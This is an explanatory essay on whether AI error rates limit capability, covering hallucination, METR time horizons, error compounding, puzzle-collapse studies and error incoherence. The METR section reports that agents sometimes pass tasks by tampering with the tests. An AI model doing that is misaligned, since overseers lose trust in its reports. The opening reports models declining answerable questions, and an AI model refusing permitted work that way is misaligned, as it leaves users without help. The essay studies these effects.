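In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not hallucinate on any of 50 questions after a simple instruction to abstain when they lacked evidence. The older GPT-3.5-turbo still hallucinated on 6% of the questions. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test was small and the models are old, so the trade-off between avoiding hallucinations and answering more questions matters more than the exact figures.

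Developers have also made recent models more cautious on difficult material. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 12 languages with questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's report, the model gave wrong answers 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate of the models compared, and said it was unsure 55.2% of the time. Although it often admitted uncertainty in that test, it had the highest share of right answers on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, at 70.2%.

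How often a model abstains can change its error rate this much without changing what it knows, so a higher hallucination rate in a newer model is weak evidence that it has reached a limit. The developer may have trained it to answer more often, perhaps because many tests reward guessing.

### The effect of reasoning

Comparing o3 with o1 can't show whether adding reasoning training makes a model hallucinate more, because both are reasoning models. The o3 result still led some people to suspect that reasoning itself causes hallucination.

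A better comparison uses one model at different reasoning settings, which change how long it reasons but not its weights. On the harder version of AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2 answered 77% of the questions correctly at its "high" setting, 78% at "xhigh" and 79% at "max". The net scores were 64, 65 and 67, so longer reasoning raised accuracy slightly while the overall error rate stayed at 12–13%.

CodingFleet claims the opposite, that reasoning modes multiply hallucination by two or three across all model families. It bases this on Vectara's summaries and AA-Omniscience, so the claim may hold for summaries even if it fails for recall. A model that reasons at length about a text has more chances to add something that is not in it. However, CodingFleet is a vendor's blog, and its multiplier does not fit the results for Fable 5.2.

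OpenAI found that Astra's advantage over Sol on user-reported errors was particularly large when the models reasoned very little. At least some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than longer reasoning, such as better knowledge or abstaining more readily. To measure the effect of reasoning training, a developer would need to train two copies of the same model, only one of them with reasoning training, and give both the same questions and the same encouragement to abstain.

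## How errors add up over long tasks

A model that rarely gets a single question wrong can still fail at most long jobs, because a long job gives it more chances to make a mistake. This may be the most intuitive version of premise 2. If errors accumulate and nothing corrects them, even a very accurate system cannot finish work beyond a certain length.

### LeCun's argument

We can picture all possible texts as a branching tree, where each branch is a choice of token and some of the paths are correct answers to a given question. LeCun supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the model off the correct paths for good. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

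P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, the model has a 37% chance of still being right after 100 tokens and about a 1 in 23,000 chance after 1,000. LeCun concludes that researchers need a different kind of model.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the chance of error is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from an error. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) sets out these three assumptions.

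Even if all three assumptions held, they would not set a fixed limit on answer length, because e could be very small. A model that gets 90% of its 10,000-token answers right needs an e of about 1 in 95,000. Each tenfold cut in e allows answers ten times as long at the same success rate.

The first assumption makes that target look harder to meet than it is. Most tokens in an answer carry little risk of error, because either many words would work or only one would be grammatical. If only one token in 100 involves a real decision, a 10,000-token answer contains 100 decisions, and the model can meet the target while getting about one decision in 950 wrong.

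Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose a model has an e of 2% on half of all questions and zero on the other half. Its average e is 1%, as before, but it gets about 50% of 1,000-token answers right, rather than 0.004%, because the errors all fall on the same questions. The model still almost always fails on the hard half.

### Errors that can be repaired

The third assumption matters most. A reasoning model can write a wrong intermediate result and later correct it. The chance of a right answer then goes up as the text gets longer, which is impossible under LeCun's formula.

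Miranda describes a simple alternative in which the system is either on track or off track at each step. It leaves the track with probability e and returns with probability r. In the long run, it is on track r/(r + e) of the time. With e at 1%, the results are:

| Chance of repair per step | On track after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (LeCun's assumption) | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
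| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 20% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

If the system has a 20% chance of repairing an error at each step, the length of the task hardly affects the chance of success. The system still makes nine or ten errors in 1,000 steps and takes about five steps to fix each one, so errors delay the task but rarely ruin it.

Some errors are permanent, though. An agent can rewrite a faulty paragraph but can't take back a payment or an email. Suppose that one error in 100 is permanent. The chance of avoiding all permanent errors is then about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. This is the same exponential decline that LeCun described, but over tasks 100 times longer. The rate of errors the system fails to fix therefore limits long tasks, and it can be far below the system's total error rate.

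Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits real systems that use a strict checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean. If the formula that includes repair fits better, LeCun's argument is a reason to give language models checkers rather than abandon them.

LeCun could still be right about long texts, because a model's chance of error may rise as its answer goes on. The model learns to continue human writing. Once it has made a few unusual mistakes, its own text may look unlike anything it trained on, which may make its next token even less reliable.

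Errors probably add up more seriously in some subjects than in others. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, so models have trained on many examples of recovering from them. It contains far fewer of the false starts behind scientific papers, because people rarely publish those. Reinforcement learning partly makes up for this, because the model trains on its own attempts, including ones that begin badly.

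### How METR measures long tasks

An agent's work is hard to divide into comparable steps, so METR uses human working time instead. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. α depends on how capable the agent is, and β on how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to one half gives a 50% time horizon of 2^(α/β).

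The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, so an employee who knows the work might need much less time.

METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task.

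### A half-life for AI agents

In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results looked like radioactive decay, in which an atom has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long it has already lasted. His Forethought paper, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposes that agents also fail at a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, and Ord measured it per minute of human working time.

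In this model, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-day tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-day tasks. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Ord suggested a similar explanation, that a long task is a series of subtasks and an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task. If so, the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

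The constant-hazard model fitted the data about as well as METR's curve did, with one fewer parameter. It predicted that an agent's 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

People did not fit the pattern. About half of METR's human attempts at 90-minute tasks succeeded. At a constant hazard, only 0.4% should have succeeded at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, but by its own squaring rule that is the figure for 6 hours.) People may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. Or the more able people may have done better at every length, which would produce the same result even if each person had a constant hazard.

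### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The hazard is constant over the task if k, called the shape, is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated shapes of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI models and 0.37 for people. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of the hazard after one hour.

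This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard the following month, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, but their shape parameter had barely changed, and Hamilton saw no clear link between it and model size. Progress had therefore stretched the curve over longer tasks without making its shape more like the human one.

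The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon and a very large one far from it. For a system with a 16-hour horizon, the formulas give:

| Curve | 99% horizon | 90% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 64-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours | 5.2 hours | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 50 seconds | 42 minutes | 2.4 hours | 20% |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 | 0.6 seconds | 6 minutes | 45 minutes | 31% |
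| METR's curve | 10 minutes | 1.8 hours | 4 hours | 20% |

The last row assumes that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A falling hazard therefore predicts more success on very long tasks, and less on short ones, than a constant hazard with the same horizon. With the shape of the human curve, a person with a 16-hour horizon would fail 1% of tasks that take 0.6 seconds. Nobody tested people on tasks that short, and the figure is better evidence against extrapolating the curve than for human unreliability.

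METR's curve and the Weibull with shape 0.6 give matching predictions for 64-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 12. In Hamilton's fits, the difference was about 20-fold. METR's curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before looking at the data. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

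A more basic problem is that METR gives agents different tasks at each length, and some are much harder than others that take people the same time. This makes it hard to read any of these curves as a record of what happens during a task.

Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, with a half-life of 1 hour for half the tasks (the hard ones) and 16 hours for the rest (the easy ones). An agent would succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. If we treat these figures as a single survival curve, the hazard appears to fall from 27% in the first hour to only about 4% an hour between the eighth and the sixteenth, even though it is constant within each task. This happens because the agent has failed most of the hard tasks by then, so its successes at longer lengths come almost entirely from the easy ones.

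*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. A Weibull shape below 1 doesn't determine which of these is happening either. The reanalysis that changed Ord's mind therefore can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task.

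METR's data show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how difficult they are for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that failed at random moments would have mixed results on most of these tasks.

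Repeated runs help to separate the two effects. Completing a two-hour task once is as hard as completing a similar one-hour task twice in a row if the hazard is constant, and harder if the hazard rises. With a constant hazard, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Under Zhao's model, this implies a shape of about 1.6, meaning that the hazard rises during a task. Another group independently found shapes above 1 after correcting for differences between tasks.

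These corrections themselves assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. METR's data can't confirm this because each task has only one length. To test it, researchers have to build tasks whose length they can change.

### Experiments that count the steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether models could carry out a very simple plan over many turns. The researchers gave each model a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn they named some of the words and asked for a running total of their numbers. The model didn't have to make a plan or know anything beyond the list, so any failure was in carrying out the plan.

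They first pointed out how much small gains in accuracy can matter. If errors are independent and permanent, a model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

An improvement in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% can look like a plateau, because a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. Under LeCun's formula, where a fixed error rate makes the chance of success shrink exponentially with task length, the same improvement lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Larger models did complete many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

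However, the errors were not independent. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the number of mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers. Models made more errors when that record contained more. This drift makes LeCun's conclusion plausible for long texts, and increasing model size did not remove it. But reasoning before each answer greatly reduced it and let models complete many more steps in one go. The effect is therefore a weakness of some systems, not an unavoidable result of writing one token at a time.

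Zhao's experiments tested whether a model completes the first part of a long task as reliably as it completes the same steps on their own. The task was to start from a number and repeatedly multiply and add, using numbers from two lists. The 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when the task continued to step 48.

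The result held in all four experiments. With the second model, gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs that got the first 48 steps right was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

Errors also came faster in the second half of a task. If the average chance of failing at the next step had stayed level or fallen from the first half to the second in every problem, the share of runs that completed all 48 steps would have been at least the average across problems of the squared chance of completing 24. Qwen3-8B's share was about 50 percentage points below that minimum. On the 96-step task, gpt-oss-20b's share was 13 points below the corresponding minimum.

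This supports premise 2 in its task-length sense, since adding steps made even the existing steps less reliable. But most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In the experiment that separated the causes, the longer lists accounted for 11.5 points of lost accuracy and the request for more steps for only 1.3, while a difference in wording took 3.3 points off the total. Giving the model its numbers in smaller batches might therefore avoid much of the loss. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists explained only about half of the effect. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so a leading agent on a software project could behave differently.

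### The growth of time horizons

For any given agent, error rises with the length of the task. Whether this limits AI depends on how fast the task length at which agents fail increases as they improve.

METR's original study found that since 2019 the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days) and the 80% horizon every 213 days. Agents' reliability was therefore improving as fast as their capability. If the hazard is constant throughout a task, as Forethought proposes, it was halving about every seven months. If failure times instead follow a Weibull distribution with a shape of 0.6, the hazard at each point in a task would have to fall by only about a third for every horizon to double.

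Later models kept up this pace or exceeded it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, that prediction seemed much too low to her.

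GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was about 4 minutes. Just under three years later, Opus 4.6's was roughly 180 times as long, which means the horizon doubled about every five months. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the ends of that range give doubling times of about five and a half months and three and a half months.

Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the first three doublings after GPT-4 may reflect only a modest improvement. This can't explain the later doublings, and Fithian's analysis does not challenge the exponential growth itself.

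### Too few long tasks

The exact time horizons of the newest models are much less certain than the overall trend. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already succeed at most of it. The task length at which such a model would succeed half the time is then longer than nearly all the tasks in the set, so the estimate of that length depends on a few results. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

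METR introduced its new suite of tasks in November 2026, but the title of the report by Kinniment and colleagues still describes capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

The human completion times are a second source of error. Even among the shorter tasks, METR sometimes had too few successful attempts to measure a time. By Fithian's count, 29% of all tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR also averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up.

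ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to see how much errors in the human times matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount also multiplies every horizon by that amount, so it doesn't affect the growth rate.

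An error that grew with task length would not cancel in this way. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. METR would then underestimate the best models' horizons, and true progress would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Undetected cheating has the opposite effect, making an agent's horizon too long. Because a program scores the tasks, an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the test. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. A missed case matters more on a very long task than on a short one, because there are far fewer very long tasks.

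### Reliability above 50%

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has objected to the 50% standard because few jobs would tolerate failure half the time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may be of little use for 12-hour tasks if someone has to check all its work and redo half of it.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is large. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's estimates for o3 and GPT-5, which we can compare with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's:

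| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Weibull shape that gives this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 0.83 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.67 |

The ratio grew over these three models, which would mean reliability improved more slowly than the 50% horizon during 2025. Three noisy estimates can't establish a trend, but Ord noticed something similar in Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon and only an average 80% one. The 80% horizon is also quite uncertain. Zhao cites an analysis in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the estimate by about a factor of ten.

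If the ratio stays constant, the gap delays high reliability on long tasks but doesn't prevent it. If horizons double every seven months, an 80% horizon that is a fifth of the 50% horizon reaches any given task length about 16 months after the 50% horizon does. For 99% reliability, the delay is about three and a half years with a constant hazard and six years with a shape parameter of 0.6. These are long delays for anyone who wants to use agents without supervision.

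Nobody has confirmed the 99% figures directly. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

Marcus's objection is stronger for the messier work outside METR's tests. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

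Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's use in their own research. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections estimate each model's horizon from its score on Epoch AI's index and are not METR measurements. Some of the difference may come from that conversion, but a factor of 33 is still too large to ignore. If horizons double every seven months, real research work would be about three years behind the projections. The delay could be longer, because Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict.

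## How errors change as problems get harder

A problem can be too hard for a model even if its solution is short. Some researchers report that a model solves nearly every problem up to some level of difficulty and almost none beyond it. This sharp drop looks much more like a limit on capability than a gradual rise in errors would, because with a gradual rise, better models could solve increasingly hard problems.

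Nouha Dziri and colleagues published an early study of this kind, "Faith and Fate", in 2023. In one task, a model has to pick the numbers from a list that give the largest possible sum, without picking two neighbours. For the list 4, 5, 4, 1, starting with the largest number gives 5 + 1 = 6, but 4 + 4 = 8 is better. Models of the time did much worse as such problems grew. Dziri and colleagues argued that the models were matching pieces of problems from their training data instead of following a general method.

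### Apple's puzzles

The best-known version of the claim is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on top of a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor can be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps the red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

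The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers more directly. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds failed almost every time, although the reasoning models could solve larger puzzles before reaching that point.

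As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning until the puzzles were close to the size at which accuracy collapsed. Then the models started writing less, even though most had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues think this shows a limit on how far extra reasoning can help.

Even when the prompt spelled out the method for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so that the models only had to carry it out, they failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it.

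### Objections to the puzzles

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with a lot of help from Claude Opus. According to The Decoder, Lawsen meant it as a joke and said it was full of errors. Even so, one of its three main objections is correct, and other researchers have taken the other two seriously.

The first explanation is that the models reached their output limit. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, more than the models could write. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they point out that the collapse began at only seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. With ten disks, the first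 wrong move usually came within the first 100 of 1,023.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had already reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled from four disks. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves, but they went back and forth without reaching the goal.

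The second objection is that some of the puzzles were impossible. Lawsen points out in a reply, also titled *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. They now use only River Crossing puzzles with up to five pairs, and say that most models already fail at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

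In River Crossing, neither the number of people nor the number of moves is a good measure of difficulty. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, it reliably solved the one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is simple because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back until everyone is across, without any actor leaving their agent. All 197 crossings follow this pattern, while no such simple pattern works for the smaller puzzles.

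The third objection is that the models could have solved the puzzles by writing a program. In Lawsen's test, several models used fewer than 5,000 tokens to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so reproducing one reveals little about a model's ability to reason. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why we should judge a language model without its tools, since even ordinary chatbots can run code.

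Shojaee and colleagues' answer is reasonable if the question is what a model can work out by itself. But a limit on AI would have to apply to the whole system, including its tools, and these experiments don't test that.

### How small errors can cause a collapse

A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden change in the model. Suppose, as in LeCun's argument, that a model has the same small chance of error on every move and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of solving Tower of Hanoi would be:

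| Disks | Moves | If 99.5% of moves are right | If 99.95% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 13% |

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of finishing without an error. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time solves most five-disk puzzles but almost no ten-disk ones, even though its accuracy per move is the same in both. A model with a tenth of that error rate can complete ten times as many moves with the same chance of success, but that is only enough for about three more disks.

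*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation with a ten-disk puzzle. It asked models for only the first few moves and varied the number of moves requested. It also shuffled the disks' labels so the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the results fitted a formula for the build-up of small random errors. The formula also fitted the number-picking task from "Faith and Fate", even though the prompt spelled out the method. The paper concludes that the models' reasoning did not fail. This would also explain why the models Apple tested did no better when given the method, since their difficulty was in carrying it out.

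Shojaee and colleagues have some evidence that random token choices don't cause the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always writes the most likely token, and it collapsed on even smaller puzzles, at 8 disks instead of 9 in Tower of Hanoi and at 4 blocks instead of 30 in Blocks World. But a model can also make small mistakes in its internal calculations, and setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove those.

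A constant error rate can't explain all the results. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. It also solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If so, the point of collapse depends partly on the training data, which developers can change.

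Puzzle size is also a poor scale for comparing different puzzles, so a collapse at size 10 would mean something quite different in each. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that how far a model can get depends on how local the effect of each move is, how many moves are possible at each point, and how fast the solution lengthens as the puzzle grows. At size 10, the hardest Blocks World puzzles take at least 10 moves, Checker Jumping takes 120 and Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023.

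### Newer models on similar puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both much newer than those in Apple's study. Accuracy still fell abruptly as the puzzles got harder, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and better results on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

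An abrupt fall in accuracy as problems get harder doesn't show whether a model is reasoning. Utsho and colleagues argue that it suggests the model is only matching patterns, because a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually. But their own formula for success on Tower of Hanoi is pᴸ, where p is the chance of getting a step right and L is the number of steps. As the table above shows, this falls abruptly with the number of disks even if p never changes.

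"The Illusion of Thinking" defines the collapse threshold as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest. Every declining curve has a steepest point, so this method would find a "threshold" in a gentle decline too. The paper's printed program for checking Checker Jumping solutions lets a checker jump over one of its own colour, which the rules forbid. If the experiments used that version, some of the accepted solutions may be wrong.

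Still, the overall finding is probably right. Without tools, any given model nearly always fails at puzzles that are hard enough. That supports premise 2 if complexity means difficulty. It would support a ceiling only if the difficulty at which models fail stayed the same as they improved. Apple's results count slightly against this, since the reasoning models solved harder puzzles than the same models without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than all six models that Utsho and colleagues tested, so the thresholds may be higher now.

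### When longer reasoning hurts

Harder problems may need more reasoning, which could itself introduce errors. Shojaee and colleagues examined the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced while reasoning about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With one to four disks, it often found the right solution early and then went on to produce wrong ones. With five to seven, it usually produced wrong solutions first and found the right one late. With eight or more, it almost never found the right one.

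On easy problems, extra reasoning can be wasteful or even harmful. Hägele and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 in which longer reasoning made models less accurate. They also cite a study which found that deleting the failed attempts from a model's reasoning improved its accuracy. Failed approaches may therefore still influence a model after it has identified them as failures.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so comparing long answers with short ones can exaggerate this effect. The long answers would contain more errors even if reasoning always helped. Hägele and colleagues made two better comparisons on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

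In one comparison, researchers raised the reasoning budget, the setting that controls how much a model can reason before it answers. This made the models more accurate. In the other, they kept the budget the same and split each model's attempts at a question into a longer half and a shorter half. On these questions, at least, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were less consistent.

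### Bias and variance

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a bias, while one that is right on average but gives a different reading each time has variance. An AI model can go wrong in both ways, giving the same wrong answer to a question every time or a different answer on each attempt.

Statisticians can split a model's total error into these two parts. For a multiple-choice question, let y be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Let f describe one answer in the same way, with 1 for the option the model chose, and let f̄ be the average of f over many attempts. Adding up over the options gives:

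bias² = Σ(y − f̄)²

variance = average over attempts of Σ(f − f̄)²

error = bias² + variance

On this scale, a right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that is variance, with both totals taken over a whole set of questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Here are four imaginary models answering one question, to which the right answer is A:

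| | Share of answers A / B / C / D | Error rate | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Model 2 | 40 / 60 / 0 / 0% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Model 3 | 40 / 20 / 20 / 20% | 60% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Model 4 | 80 / 20 / 0 / 0% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |

Models 2 and 3 are wrong equally often, but Model 3 has higher error-incoherence because its wrong answers are more scattered. Model 4 is wrong a third as often as Model 2, but its error-incoherence is twice as high. If all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy, so any improvement short of perfect accuracy raises it.

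### The "hot mess" experiments

The idea behind Hägele and colleagues' paper comes from a 2023 survey by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Four people drew up a list of 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well we can explain their behaviour as the pursuit of a consistent set of goals. Within each category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent, or more of a "hot mess".

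This was a small survey of opinions, and intelligent beings may seem less coherent simply because their plans are harder to understand. Hägele and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in the errors of real models.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, the general-knowledge exam MMLU, the SWE-bench programming tasks, and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety. They collected at least 30 answers to each question in nearly every test. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three answers for each set. Most of their main results use a version of bias and variance based on the logarithms of probabilities, but the version above gave similar results.

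The clearest finding is that, for every model tested, errors were less consistent on questions that led to longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, errors were also less consistent when the model took more actions. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy MMLU questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate for easy and hard questions as the models grew, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly. The Gemma 3 family showed the same tendency on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not.

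Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that takes small steps downhill toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

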